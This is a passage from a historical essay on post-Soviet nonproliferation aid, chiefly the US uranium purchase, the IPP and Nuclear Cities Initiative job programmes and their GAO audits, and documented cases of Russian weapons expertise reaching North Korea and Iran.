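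The work was also more likely to last than most grant-funded research, because Russia needed it. VNIIEF developed detectors to catch people removing nuclear material and installed them at other Minatom sites. Ryabev recalled a few cases in the early 1990s in which institute insiders took hundreds of grams of material. In the same interview he said Russia had never lost any, so he may have meant that the authorities recovered what was taken.

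GAO reported that Russia refused the programme access to major facilities in three of the closed nuclear cities. The United States spent more than $1 billion on security at Russian nuclear sites before Russia ended most of this cooperation in 2014.

### The uranium purchase agreement

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads as fuel for its power stations. Russian plants first had to dilute the uranium because power stations cannot use it at weapons strength. For example, mixing one kilogram of uranium containing 90 per cent uranium-235 with 26 kilograms of natural uranium produces 27 kilograms at about 4 per cent, which suits an ordinary reactor but is useless for a bomb. The first shipments arrived in 1995, according to *Improving U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* in Issues in Science and Technology.

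Bunn and colleagues put Russia's income from the uranium agreement at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The table compares this with the money from other American and international sources. The ISTC and material protection figures cover only the nuclear cities.

| Source | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos science contracts | about $550,000 in 1996 | Mainly VNIIEF |
| ISTC grants | about $10 million in 1998 | Scientists, mostly in Sarov and Snezhinsk |
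| Protection of fissile material | $10–20 million in 1997 | Labour and equipment |
| Uranium purchases | hundreds of millions of dollars a year | The Russian government, Minatom and the plants, in unknown shares |

The agreement could be so large because the American side recovered the purchase price by selling the fuel to power companies. It cost taxpayers almost nothing, and Congress did not have to find the money each year. The fuel had a world market, while there was very little demand for Russian scientists' civilian research. The payments also gave Russia a reason to keep dismantling warheads.

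Novouralsk, Zelenogorsk, Seversk and Ozersk, four of the ten cities, gained directly. All four had income from diluting uranium and from other foreign contracts for nuclear services, and Bunn and colleagues considered them generally less desperate than the rest. The four cities had about 52,000 of the 117,700 nuclear workers counted in 2000. These included specialists in uranium enrichment and plutonium, so the agreement probably also helped reduce the risk of a brain drain.

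The other cities did less well. Zheleznogorsk had to keep running a plutonium reactor because the reactor heated the city, but the state no longer paid for the plutonium. The three cities that only assembled warheads were probably in desperate trouble, and Russia's security services kept nearly all foreigners away from them.

Sarov and Snezhinsk depended on Minatom to share its earnings. Ryabev said the minister used part of the profits from uranium enrichment and nuclear power to support weapons specialists, and that the uranium agreement gave him more to spend. Ryabev thought it critical that Yeltsin had rejected proposals to split the ministry's weapons work from its energy business, since a separate weapons agency would have had nothing to sell. Nobody outside the Russian government knew how much of the uranium money reached the institutes. The money did not prevent the wage arrears of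 1996 to 1998.

### Who kept the institutes alive

In May 1997 the directors of the two design institutes told Bunn and colleagues that foreign programmes had supplied 7 per cent of VNIIEF's budget and 9 per cent of VNIITF's in 1996. On these figures, more than nine-tenths of the institutes' money came from inside Russia, and foreign governments would have had to spend many times more to keep the institutes running.

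The percentages probably understate how much the foreign money mattered to its recipients. They may refer to the budgets the state approved, much of which it never paid. In a year when the state paid only half of what it owed, the foreign share of the money received would have risen to about 13 per cent at VNIIEF and 17 per cent at VNIITF. Any uranium income that Minatom passed on would probably have counted as Russian money, although an American buyer had paid it.

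Ryabev's assessment fits these numbers. He said that Russia used every source of funding it could find and that the aid was "considerable support", but that the complex would have survived without it. As a former Russian minister, he might have had reason to play down foreign help, but the directors had no such reason when they spoke to Americans who were arguing for more aid.

### How much trust achieved

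Participants on both sides believe that personal trust achieved what formal negotiations could not. The best evidence is from 1994, when it took only a telephone call and a weekend to settle a question that two years of official talks had left unresolved. The first science contracts also came more than a year before the ISTC opened. In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) calls direct cooperation between laboratories "especially crucial" in dealing with the nuclear dangers that followed the Soviet collapse.

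Augustson and his colleagues met their Russian partners on material control at an official Nunn-Lugar meeting in Nebraska in August 1992 and had been discussing designs with them ever since, so much of the technical planning was done by the time the approval came. The laboratories could also pay Russian workers and buy Russian equipment, which the Pentagon would not do. Joe Pilat, another Los Alamos participant, said the Russian bureaucracy was at least as much to blame for the stalemate as the American one. Hecker said the Nunn-Lugar law protected the laboratories from the charge of making policy on their own.

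A few dozen scientists also could not pay for security upgrades at dozens of sites through friendship alone. *The Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation* concludes that the work went best when officials set the goals and found the money while scientists built trust and ran the projects. That seems fairer than giving either group all the credit. The paper blames the slowdown after the late 1990s mainly on too much bureaucratic control in both countries.

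In 1996 Hecker thought the science projects had helped to stabilise the institutes, but he doubted that they had moved any scientists into civilian work, and he did not consider that a realistic goal. He thought the main contribution to security was the control of nuclear material.

People in both countries worried about espionage. Some Americans feared that the laboratories would give away weapons secrets, or that the money would end up with the Communist Party. In Sarov, technicians physically blocked visitors who strayed a few metres from Chernyshev's generator, and Trutnev suspected that the Americans would buy Russian technology and then leave. A Russian law of July 1993 also complicated the programme to improve security at nuclear weapons facilities by making their design and security arrangements a state secret.

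Both sides screened what they shared. Younger crossed out large parts of Pavlovskii's first list of topics because they were sensitive or classified, and Ryabev vetted Russian projects for the ISTC. Hecker maintains that neither side's secrets were compromised. He is well placed to judge, but he also ran the programme, and successful spying might never have been discovered. He argued at the time that the Russians already knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did and so had little to gain by stealing. The Russians had more reason to worry, because much more of their research had been secret. Hugh Casey of Los Alamos said that this was the only international exchange he knew of in which most of the technical information flowed into the United States.

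As with the ISTC grants, critics objected that American money helped sustain Russian weapons laboratories. Ryabev's account partly supports this objection, since he said joint work on computing and explosives had a positive effect on the scientists who looked after Russia's warheads. John Shaner of Los Alamos replied that as long as Russia had nuclear weapons and material, it would be foolish to get rid of the people who knew how to look after them.

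## Attempts to create civilian jobs, 1994-2006

By 1998 foreign grants and contracts had given thousands of weapons scientists some extra income, but most of them still worked for a weapons institute. The money stopped when a project ended, and it could not help anyone the institute had dismissed. The need for permanent civilian jobs became more urgent when the Russian government planned to cut about 13,000 workers at VNIIEF and VNIITF. The US Department of Energy ran two programmes that aimed to create them. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which began in 1994, tried to turn the scientists' research into products that a company could sell. The Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI), which began in 1998, tried to attract businesses of all kinds to the closed cities.

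### IPP and the search for products

IPP divided its projects into three stages. In the first, the Energy Department paid for an American national laboratory to work directly with a former Soviet institute on finding and testing a promising technology. In the second, an American company joined and matched the government's money in cash or in staff time and equipment. In the third, the business had to survive on its own sales. By October 2007 GAO counted 447 projects in the first stage, 479 in the second and three in the third. The last figure somewhat understates IPP's success, because the department also claimed commercial success for 50 projects, most of which never formally entered the third stage.

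GAO published its first audit of IPP in February 1999, after examining 15 institutes and 79 projects, according to Internet Scout. Of the $63.5 million IPP had spent by June 1998, $23.7 million (37 per cent) went to institutes in the former Soviet Union. The other $39.8 million stayed in the United States, mostly at the Energy Department's laboratories, which ran and supervised the projects. Nobody knew how much the scientists received, because overheads, taxes and other fees came out of the institutes' share first.

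IPP also had trouble spending its budget. In *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*, Senator Joseph Biden puts its funding through fiscal year 1998 at $114 million, nearly twice what it had spent by June of that year.

GAO's auditors concluded that IPP had succeeded in employing weapons scientists on research but had not turned the research into long-term jobs. Government Executive's *Avoiding Armageddon* (1999) puts the number of scientists in the programme at more than 6,100. This figure may be unreliable, since the auditors found that IPP officials did not always know how many scientists they were paying.

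One of the failed projects cost nearly $300,000. Russian biological warfare institutes believed they had developed a protein that killed cockroaches without a harmful dust, so it could be used inside computers and submarines. Government Executive's *Building a Better Cockroach Toxin* (1999) reports that American researchers could not reproduce the toxin. Some research always fails, but a company spending its own money might have tested the toxin earlier.

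In response to the audit, the Energy Department stopped funding basic research, required every new project to include an American company, and began paying scientists directly and tax-free, as the ISTC did. Congress also limited the laboratories to 35 per cent of IPP's money starting in the 2000 fiscal year, a rule still in the US Code in 2012.

### The target of 30,000 to 50,000 jobs

IPP worked with institutes across the former Soviet Union, and only a small part of its money went to the closed nuclear cities. Between 1994 and early 2001 it spent just over $13 million on about 100 projects in five of them. The cities needed far more if Russia was going to shrink its weapons complex. In July 1998 Vice President Al Gore and Russia's prime minister issued a joint statement that linked nuclear disarmament to civilian work for former weapons staff. Their governments signed the NCI agreement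 in September, a few weeks after Russia's financial crash.

Russian officials said that the cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years, enough for between a quarter and two-fifths of the roughly 122,000 people then employed at the key nuclear enterprises. The United States agreed to share its experience of closing weapons plants, teach people to write business plans, and help them find investors, but it did not promise to pay for all the jobs. In 1999 Energy Department officials thought NCI might cost $600 million over five years, or $12,000 to $20,000 for each job in the target.

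NCI started in three pilot cities, Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. Sarov and Snezhinsk had the two design institutes, and Zheleznogorsk had a plutonium plant whose product the state no longer bought. The three cities' nuclear enterprises employed about 39,000 people in 2000, roughly as many as the national target. In 1999 GAO advised the department not to expand NCI until it had shown that it could create jobs in these cities.

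American law also allowed NCI to work at two warhead assembly plants, Avangard in Sarov and Start in Zarechny. NTI, an American foundation that works on nuclear security, reports that Russia would not let NCI into Start until the programme had succeeded at Avangard.

NCI could work only in the municipal part of each city, outside the institutes' secret areas. The Energy Department hoped that businesses would grow there while the secret areas shrank. It also expected scientists to be less likely to leave if their relatives and friends had work nearby. GAO was sceptical from the beginning because IPP had had so little commercial success. In its 1999 audit, it predicted that NCI would probably be a subsidy for Russia for many years.

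### What NCI achieved in its first two years

GAO audited NCI between August 2000 and April 2001. Its auditors reviewed every project, spoke to the laboratory staff responsible for each one, visited Sarov, and asked companies what would make them invest. The department and its laboratories had not kept consistent records of where they spent the money, so the auditors designed a standard form with NCI's budget officer and checked each laboratory's figures.

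The US General Accounting Office found that the Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent $15.9 million by December 2000. About $11.2 million, or 70 per cent, was spent in the United States, and $4.7 million went to work in Russia. The US national laboratories accounted for $10.7 million of the American share. About 41 per cent of that was overheads for services such as processing contracts and travel, which came to $4.4 million, almost as much as the programme spent in Russia.

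The money paid for 26 projects, which employed about 370 people, mostly on part-time research for the American laboratories. About half the projects were not designed to create jobs for weapons scientists. They included school exchanges, health care, business training and a loan scheme. The department argued that better services would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the company officials the auditors interviewed said such improvements would make them more likely to invest. Minatom wanted NCI to pay only for projects that led directly to jobs.

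Eight of the projects aimed to set up lasting businesses, but by early 2001 only one had created any jobs. It supported a company that sold and serviced bar-code equipment, which six employees of the weapons institute in Snezhinsk had left to form. NCI allocated $395,000 to the company, which paid for its office, equipment and salaries.

NCI's total spending comes to about $43,000 for each of the 370 jobs, most of which were part-time. At that rate, Russia's target of 30,000 to 50,000 jobs would have cost $1.3 billion to $2.15 billion. Counting only the money spent in Russia, the figures are about $13,000 per job and $380 million to $640 million for the target. The table shows the same calculation for individual projects. The figure of 150 people at the computing centre is based on the department's statement that the centre generated about 40 per cent of NCI's work.

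| What the cost covers | Cost | Jobs | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NCI spending to December 2000 | $15.9 million | 370, mostly part-time | $43,000 |
| NCI spending in Russia only | $4.7 million | 370, mostly part-time | $13,000 |
| Sarov Open Computing Center, money spent | $1.2 million | about 150, mostly part-time | $8,000 |
| Avangard dialysis plant, money allocated | $2.8 million | 150 planned, full-time | $19,000 |
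| Snezhinsk bar-code company, money allocated | $395,000 | 6 founders | $66,000 |

These figures are rough, especially for NCI as a whole. Laboratory staff did much of their work at the start of a project, when they had to find Russian partners and write contracts, so the cost per job might have fallen later. The total also includes school exchanges and other projects that nobody expected to create jobs. But the calculation also understates the cost, because most of the jobs were part-time, so a full-time equivalent cost more than $43,000, and because it leaves out the salaries of the department's own NCI staff, about $1.2 million in the 2000 fiscal year, which came from a separate budget. Nobody knew how many of the jobs would survive once American money stopped.

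Russian officials wanted about 1,500 new jobs a year in the nuclear cities. At $43,000 each, these would have cost about $65 million a year, but Congress gave the Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) $26.6 million for 2001. Even at 1,500 jobs a year, Russia would have needed at least 20 years to reach its overall target.

The job figures may understate what the loan scheme achieved. NCI gave the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) $1.5 million to set up lending offices in the three cities, and the bank lent from its own funds. By February 2001 it had made 279 loans, averaging under $4,000, and no borrower was more than 30 days behind. Most of the borrowers in Snezhinsk ran shops or small wholesale businesses, though about a third were former engineers, physicists or computer specialists from the institute. Minatom's first deputy minister complained about the interest rate of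 about 38 per cent and said that butcher and flower shops did not solve the problem of weapons scientists. The bank replied that any business helped a city in which almost every family depended on the institute. That argument is reasonable if the aim was to diversify the economy, but such shops were unlikely to give warhead designers new careers.

### The computing centre and the dialysis plant

NCI's largest project was the Open Computing Center, which opened in the municipal part of Sarov in 1999. A Western manufacturer had broken American export law by selling 16 powerful computers to Russia, and they ended up at VNIIEF. Minatom agreed to take the computers apart and move them to the new centre, and in return NCI helped to pay for it.

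The centre's programmers mostly did contract research for Los Alamos, including computer models for the oil and gas industry and studies of the strength of materials. They worked there part-time and kept their weapons jobs and salaries at VNIIEF. A Los Alamos official admitted that his laboratory had not benefited directly from the research, but thought the work made the programmers more attractive to Western companies.

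By early 2001, an international bank had hired the centre to develop electronic banking software as a trial. NCI also introduced the centre's programmers to an American firm that needed software to analyse fluid flow in car engines and turbines, and set aside $40,000 to test four of them on sample problems. The firm then trained them in the United States and signed a commercial contract on 30 March. The department expected the centre to employ more than 500 people by 2005, but the centre's director hoped only that it would support itself within seven years.

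The dialysis project was different because it would have taken people out of weapons work completely. Avangard had assembled and dismantled warheads, but it had also made dialysis machines for several years. A Western medical company wanted to sell in Russia and needed a local partner. NCI spent several hundred thousand dollars making former weapons assembly buildings available for commercial use, and the US energy secretary went to Sarov in August 2000 to open them as a "technopark".

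The company planned to make disposable dialysis products there and to employ about 150 of Avangard's assembly workers full-time, with perhaps 1,000 jobs later. In January 2001 one of its officials was optimistic about starting production by the end of the year, but the audit ended too soon to show whether it did. By then NCI had succeeded in opening part of a weapons plant to commercial use, but the dialysis jobs were still only planned.

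The most successful business the auditors saw in Sarov had received no American government money. In the early 1990s a Russian-speaking employee of a large American computer company suggested that it hire mathematicians from the closed cities. The company first employed fewer than ten people in Sarov and had about 100 there by 2000. They worked full-time, had left VNIIEF's payroll, and earned up to three times their old salaries. VNIIEF owned part of the operation, which probably helped win the institute's support.

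This company needed the scientists' skills, and software is easy to send out of a closed city. An official who oversaw the work advised NCI to match Russian researchers to Western companies' needs instead of starting new businesses in the cities. But 100 jobs in seven years was very few compared with the cuts planned at VNIIEF, and the most employable programmers were probably among those hired. Older machinists and guards would have been much harder to place.

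### Why so few businesses came

Visitors to a closed city had to apply for permission at least 45 days before arriving, and Russia could refuse. The Energy Department listed 25 refusals between 1999 and February 2001, affecting its own staff, a senator, a member of the House of Representatives and the head of the American military's Strategic Command. Russia later approved many of these requests, and a Minatom official said that the problem was greatly exaggerated because hundreds of people had come to Russia for NCI. But a factory is hard to run if engineers have to wait six weeks to repair a machine, and several company officials told the auditors that the delay would cause them serious problems.

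Access rules also depended on which programme a visitor represented. One American laboratory official asked to see equipment in Snezhinsk for an NCI project on fibre optics. He had seen the same equipment two years earlier on an IPP visit, but the city would not let NCI staff into the institute, and the department cancelled the project.

Some Russian officials were wary of the Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI), alleging that the United States was using it to obtain weapons data. Minatom's first deputy minister said that the programme's slow progress strengthened their case. He had expected 65 per cent of the money to go to Russia and wanted to know what had happened to it.

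The cities were also far from markets, and the Russian economy was weak. Residents were well educated but had little business experience. NCI often chose its projects badly. Its director admitted that he had approved them without a full review, to start quickly and involve the Russians. The programme spent about $114,000 on a plan to grow canola near Zheleznogorsk for cooking oil and animal feed. The weapons institute liked the idea, but the mayor preferred barley, which could also supply brewers and distillers and bring in taxes. When the laboratory official responsible tried to promote the project, Russia denied her entry to the city. Another project there, to recycle mercury-containing lamps, failed because Minatom would not move the equipment out of the restricted area.

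Requiring a business plan and a committed company would have exposed some of these problems earlier. IPP already required both, but NCI did not until January 2001, after Congress had ordered it to set up proper reviews. The department said new procedures needed time to mature. GAO reasonably asked why NCI had taken over two years to adopt rules that another programme in adjoining offices was already using.

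Restricted access to the closed cities remained a problem after the pilot phase. From 2002 the NTI foundation supported small projects there. It put $1 million into a fund that made interest-free loans to businesses in Sarov, and this created three companies. Sarov had already tried several times to build technoparks inside the city, but the difficulty of getting in deterred most investors. NTI reported that the city and its partners eventually decided to build one just outside the fence. This location solved the access problem for visitors, but the new businesses still had to recruit people whose homes and main employer were inside.

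### Payments to people who still worked on weapons

In 1999 GAO reported that some of the scientists IPP paid were still working on Russia's weapons of mass destruction. Waller (1999), in *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists*, objected that American taxpayers were paying Russian personnel who were modernising nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2001 Russian officials told GAO that most of the scientists in NCI projects were still doing weapons work and drawing a Russian salary. American payments made it easier for weapons institutes to keep such people, and could let directors spend the institutes' own money elsewhere.

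Supporters could reply that keeping scientists in place had been the aim since 1992. A designer who worked on Russian warheads and earned enough to live on had less reason to advise Iran. Russia already had thousands of warheads, so a little extra help for its institutes was unlikely to change the danger to the United States much compared with a first bomb in another country. IPP's work with such people had never been secret. *Initiatives for proliferation prevention program*, a conference paper from the Energy Department's side, states its mission as finding commercial opportunities for scientists "currently or formerly involved" with weapons of mass destruction.

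Congress accepted part of this argument. From fiscal year 2000, it banned IPP from paying anyone currently working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. The ban did not mention people working on nuclear warheads, perhaps because Russia had a recognised nuclear arsenal to look after, while treaties prohibited chemical and biological weapons.

The reply works well for research grants but much less well for NCI. The Energy Department told GAO that NCI was supposed to create jobs that moved scientists out of the weapons facilities. A programmer who worked mornings at VNIIEF and afternoons at the Open Computing Center had more income and perhaps less reason to sell secrets, but his second job did not shrink Russia's weapons complex. By NCI's own standard, the six people who left the Snezhinsk institute to sell bar-code equipment were a greater success than the 150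 or so at the computing centre.

### The 2007 audit of IPP

By 2007 the Energy Department was reporting that IPP had supplemented the incomes of over 16,770 people and created 2,790 long-term private jobs. To check both claims, GAO chose 207 of IPP's 929 projects to cover different regions, laboratories and costs, and found complete payment records for 97 of them. It also interviewed officials at 22 institutes in Russia and Ukraine, most of them in open cities. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so its percentages may not hold for IPP projects as a whole.

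The 97 projects had 6,453 participants, of whom 3,472, or 54 per cent, did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction when they applied for payment. These people received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million that the projects paid out. The department's guidance required at least 60 per cent of a project's participants to have relevant Soviet-era experience, but GAO calculated that 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

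Some of these people may have had weapons experience they did not want to declare. Officials at one American laboratory said an earlier audit was "just plain wrong" to find that 90 per cent of the staff on a project had no weapons background. They said the Russians had instructions not to discuss their weapons work. But payment records showed that the project's leader and some of his colleagues had declared their weapons experience, so the instructions cannot have stopped everybody. In another case, a laboratory official was confident that a $250,000 project supported former biological weapons scientists. The Russian project leader told GAO's auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever done such work, and the department cancelled the project. The 54 per cent is therefore uncertain, but IPP clearly paid many people who had no weapons knowledge to sell.

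Age is a firmer test because it does not depend on what participants were willing to admit. Of the participants, 972 (15 per cent) were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union broke up. Officials at ten of the 22 institutes said that IPP's money had helped them to recruit and keep younger scientists. Bellona reported that Congressman John Dingell responded to the findings with a new form of the subsidy objection, questioning whether the programme had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists. Senior staff at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory replied that older experts could pass their knowledge on, so younger colleagues were also a proliferation risk. That may be true, but by helping institutes to hire young people, IPP could also increase the number of people with weapons expertise to sell.

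Arnaudo, in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, reports that lawmakers were also worried because some facilities in the programme were supplying technology and expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. The station was not a weapons programme, but IPP existed partly to keep former Soviet nuclear experts from helping Iran.

The job figures were also too high. The department relied on what companies and institutes told it without checking. One large American company had estimated its job count by dividing its spending in Russia and Ukraine by the average salary of its Moscow engineers. A nuclear research institute credited with 350 jobs could account for no more than 160, most of them part-time. Another company claimed 250 jobs at two institutes, but production had not started at one of them. The department also counted 510 jobs from a project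 on thorium fuel for reactors, although a separate government contract had paid for more than 400 of them. When that work ended, no more than 12 people remained. Of the 2,790 jobs in total, 898 were part-time.

IPP had spent about $309 million by then, or about $111,000 per job even if all 2,790 jobs were real. That figure is a little unfair to IPP, which also aimed to give scientists a temporary income and did so for many thousands of people. But scientists told the auditors that they regularly waited between three months and a year for money they had already earned, partly because up to seven offices handled each payment.

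### The interests of the laboratories

Weiner (2011) argues in *Our Own Worst Enemy*, a study of four of the American programmes, that the interests of the institutions running them help explain their poor results. The audits contain a good deal of evidence that fits this argument. The laboratories helped choose the projects, supervised them, kept a large share of the money, and could move funds between projects without asking. One laboratory transferred about $130,000 out of two NCI projects, and NCI's director learned of it only when the laboratory asked him to replace the money.

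High overheads were sometimes avoidable. The Savannah River Site, a former weapons plant that managed several projects, normally charged about 37 per cent on such contracts, but it agreed to charge 11 per cent on its Russian work so that more money would reach Russia.

IPP also continued after some of its original reasons had weakened. The State Department had decided that certain institutes no longer needed help from the science centres, and had set criteria for ending its support. The Energy Department had no such plan, and in 2007 it was still funding 35 projects at 17 of those institutes. Its targets relied on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 weapons experts at risk, even though it had accepted in 2006 that the number was closer to 35,000. It also expanded IPP to Iraq and Libya and to research on civilian nuclear power, which a senior official described as a way to keep the programme relevant.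 By May 2007 IPP had spent $934,000 on its Libyan projects, of which 97 per cent went to the American laboratories.

Some of this has less cynical explanations. The State Department had asked for help in Iraq and Libya, and somebody had to supervise small projects in cities that were hard to visit. The laboratories also had contacts in Sarov and Snezhinsk that no other American organisation could match, and these had made it possible to improve the protection of plutonium. On the Russian side, Minatom preferred large projects that it could direct itself, while the weapons institutes wanted to keep their best people.

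The laboratories were better suited to joint physics, where both sides were experts, than to finding customers for dialysis products or canola oil. An agency with more business experience might have spent the money better, but the EBRD had that experience and also struggled with access to the cities. Better management would probably have lowered the cost of each job, but I doubt it could have produced 30,000 jobs.

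### The end of NCI and the European programmes

In 2002 the Energy Department put IPP and NCI under common management, as GAO had suggested. The National Research Council's *Innovating for Profit in Russia* (2006) reported that NCI was finishing its work in Sarov and Snezhinsk by 2006 and planned to expand to Seversk and Zarechny once the two governments had signed a new agreement. The original agreement expired without a replacement, and NCI ended in September 2006. IPP could continue because it did not depend on such an agreement.

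European governments had meanwhile developed their own plans. Italy's foreign ministry supported a European Nuclear Cities Initiative for Sarov and Snezhinsk, which Italian officials thought would cost $50 million over five years. Because they did not expect the cities to support many new businesses soon, they proposed hiring weapons scientists as contractors to work on environmental and energy problems in Europe. They wanted to concentrate on older scientists, who would find it harder to get other work in Russia.

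By December 2000 the Italians had a list of 34 possible projects, each expected to employ 20 to 50 people, for a total of 680 to 1,700 jobs. The plan was more realistic about the market than NCI's, but it would have left the scientists dependent on European public money. Its funding was still uncertain in early 2001. A European Commission official explained that some member states did not see unemployed weapons scientists as a serious threat and preferred to spend money on securing nuclear material.

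Britain's Closed Nuclear Cities Partnership gave investment grants to commercial projects in six cities, trained staff, and helped to find British partners. Personnel Today put the partnership's spending at about £3 million a year, at a time when its approved projects were expected to create around 350 jobs. Many of the grants helped existing companies to expand. In Snezhinsk, for example, one went to Raster Technology, a maker of cutting templates for cardboard packaging, which planned to hire engineers from VNIITF, according to RUSSOFT's *Griffiths Welcomes Boost to UK/Russia Nuclear Non-Proliferation Programme*.

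The programme later expanded to six other former Soviet countries. The British government's case study *Global Threat Reduction Programme* says the government expected the programme to exceed its goal of up to 3,000 lasting jobs by 2012, including 2,345 in the Russian closed cities. About 65 per cent of the jobs were going to former weapons scientists and technicians, against a goal of 55 per cent. A maker of heating units in Zheleznogorsk created 71 jobs, and former employees of the plutonium plant filled 42 of them. A company in Sarov that made equipment to monitor turbine vibration created ten.

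If Britain had spent £3 million a year for ten years, 3,000 jobs would have cost about £10,000 each. This is much less than the $43,000 per job in NCI's first two years, but the comparison is loose because the British total was a forecast and some of the companies might have hired people without a grant. Britain also did much of its work after the Russian economy had begun to recover, when a company in Zheleznogorsk could find customers who could afford new heating.

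## How much knowledge leaked, and why not more

The best measure of whether the grants, contracts and job schemes worked would be how many experts sold their weapons knowledge anyway. The public record contains few cases, though most sales could have stayed secret. Most of the known cases involve missiles or biological weapons, and the most serious nuclear case became public only in 2011. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, partly credited the aid programmes with the absence of any confirmed large-scale brain drain, but thought individual cases persisted.

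### The missile specialists from Miass, 1992

The Makeyev design bureau, in the Urals city of Miass, designed missiles for Soviet submarines. The missile cities were in or near open cities and had fewer restrictions than the closed nuclear ones. In February 1992 a recruiter named Anatoliy Rubtsov began looking in Miass for weapons specialists to work abroad, including in North Korea. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. The best-paid scientists at VNIITF were then earning less than $15 a month, so even his lowest offer was more than a hundred times their pay.

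The recruitment was fairly open. The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* reported that, according to Russian security official Valery Tretyakov, a man claiming to have Moscow's authorisation had approached officials in Miass. Specialists who believed him may have thought they were accepting an official contract. Members of the group had apparently already visited North Korea to see the working and living conditions, according to Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal's introduction to Tikhonov's report.

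Accounts agree that the group was arrested at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport but disagree on the date. Tretyakov put it in October 1992, the American account mentioned earlier put it in December, and a later Washington Post investigation carried by IOL put it in the summer of 1993. The group had 50 to 60 people or more, including relatives in some counts. There may have been more than one attempt, although Pikayev and Wolfsthal knew of only one by a large group. Russia expelled two North Korean diplomats over the affair, so the evidence that an attempt took place is very strong.

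The knowledge probably reached North Korea anyway, but nobody has shown publicly who transferred it or when. Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009) answered "pretty clearly 'yes'" on whether Makeyev specialists had helped North Korea copy a Soviet submarine missile, based on the airport arrests and repeated press leaks about sightings of the missile. The Washington Post obtained Russian documents with similar designs, but described the evidence that the designs ended up in North Korea as partly circumstantial. Schiller's *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (2019) studied launches, photographs and design choices, and concluded that Russian engineers appear to have supported the programme directly. Other specialists may have travelled in smaller numbers, or somebody may have sold drawings.

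### Iranian recruitment of biologists, 1992-1999

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme in April 1992, and thousands of its staff stopped receiving pay. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Tucker, 1999, in Issues in Science and Technology) describes the case of Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the institute at Obolensk. By his own account he was desperate for work, and he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and to the president of the Russian republic of Kalmykia in May 1993. He reportedly got no reply from either. His confession, made in a memoir, is good evidence that a senior expert could be willing to sell his skills and find no buyer.

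In December 1998 the New York Times reported that Iranian officials had offered former biological weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, when senior scientists in Russia were supposed to earn about $100. Most of the scientists refused. Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of an institute of the Academy of Sciences, said his institute had turned down an Iranian delegation in 1997. But scientists told the newspaper that at least five of their colleagues had gone to work in Iran.

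The evidence for the Iranian recruitment drive is strong. Schweitzer (2000), in *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower*, a chapter of *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that the journalists found Iranian business cards at several institutes near Moscow and that the directors admitted the visits had taken place. The evidence that people went to Iran is weaker because it comes from colleagues, who gave few details of what the travellers did there. Schweitzer was visiting the same institutes at the time and found the account unsettling. When he raised it in Tehran a few months later, his Iranian acquaintances told him that Washington was paranoid.

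Some other claims deserve less weight. In January 1999 the National Council of Resistance, an Iranian opposition group, said that Iran had hired several Russian scientists, some on one-year contracts. The group had an interest in making the Iranian government look dangerous. In 1995 the Sunday Times claimed that Russian experts had given Iran's programme a "quantum leap forward", but that claim would need evidence from inside the programme.

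Shalkovskyi (2002), in *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, reviewed the open literature on chemical and biological weapons scientists and concluded that a brain drain had occurred "to a very limited degree", with Iran and Syria employing some Russians. This seems a fair summary, although his thesis relied on many of the same press reports and adds little independent evidence. A Pentagon adviser estimated that about 300 of Biopreparat's roughly 9,000 scientists and engineers had emigrated, but nobody knew how many of them had gone to countries with weapons programmes.

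### An explosives specialist from Snezhinsk, 1996-2002

The most serious nuclear allegation concerns Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent much of his career at VNIITF. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives work relevant to a nuclear weapon. A member state had told the agency that the expert had worked on the same technology in his own country's weapons programme. The agency did not name him, but said he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, ostensibly to help make nanodiamonds, which are tiny diamonds formed in explosions, and that he also lectured there.

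Press reports soon identified the expert as Danilenko. He denied the allegation, telling a Russian newspaper that he was not a nuclear physicist or the founder of Iran's nuclear programme. Both statements could be true even if the allegation was correct, because the IAEA was describing help with explosives.

The agency confirmed his stay in Iran by several routes, including with the expert himself. What he taught there and whether he knew its purpose are still disputed. Nanodiamonds have civilian uses, and in 1992 Avrorin, VNIITF's scientific director, hoped that industrial diamonds would help support the institute. A skill that could help Snezhinsk convert to civilian work could therefore also be a proliferation risk in Tehran, and somebody checking only whether the contract was civilian might have approved it.

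### Transfers by firms and universities

In July 1998 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), a successor to the KGB, admitted that two Russian firms specialising in air-defence missiles had sent employees to work in Iran on false documents. The admission is good evidence because it embarrassed the Russian government. The employers had organised the trips, which was a different problem from the one Western governments had feared in 1992. Research grants to individual scientists would have done little to prevent such trips.

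Russian universities were also teaching foreign students. In the same month the government closed a training programme for Iranians at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, after repeated American complaints that the students were learning missile technology. Parrish and Robinson call this "brain drain through training". Western sources also accused the Bauman technical university in Moscow of providing similar training. Parrish and Robinson's colleagues spoke to Bauman staff in September 1999 and found that they had a weak grasp of nonproliferation. This suggests that a teacher might have passed on sensitive knowledge without thinking of it as a sale, though it is poor evidence that Bauman trained missile engineers.

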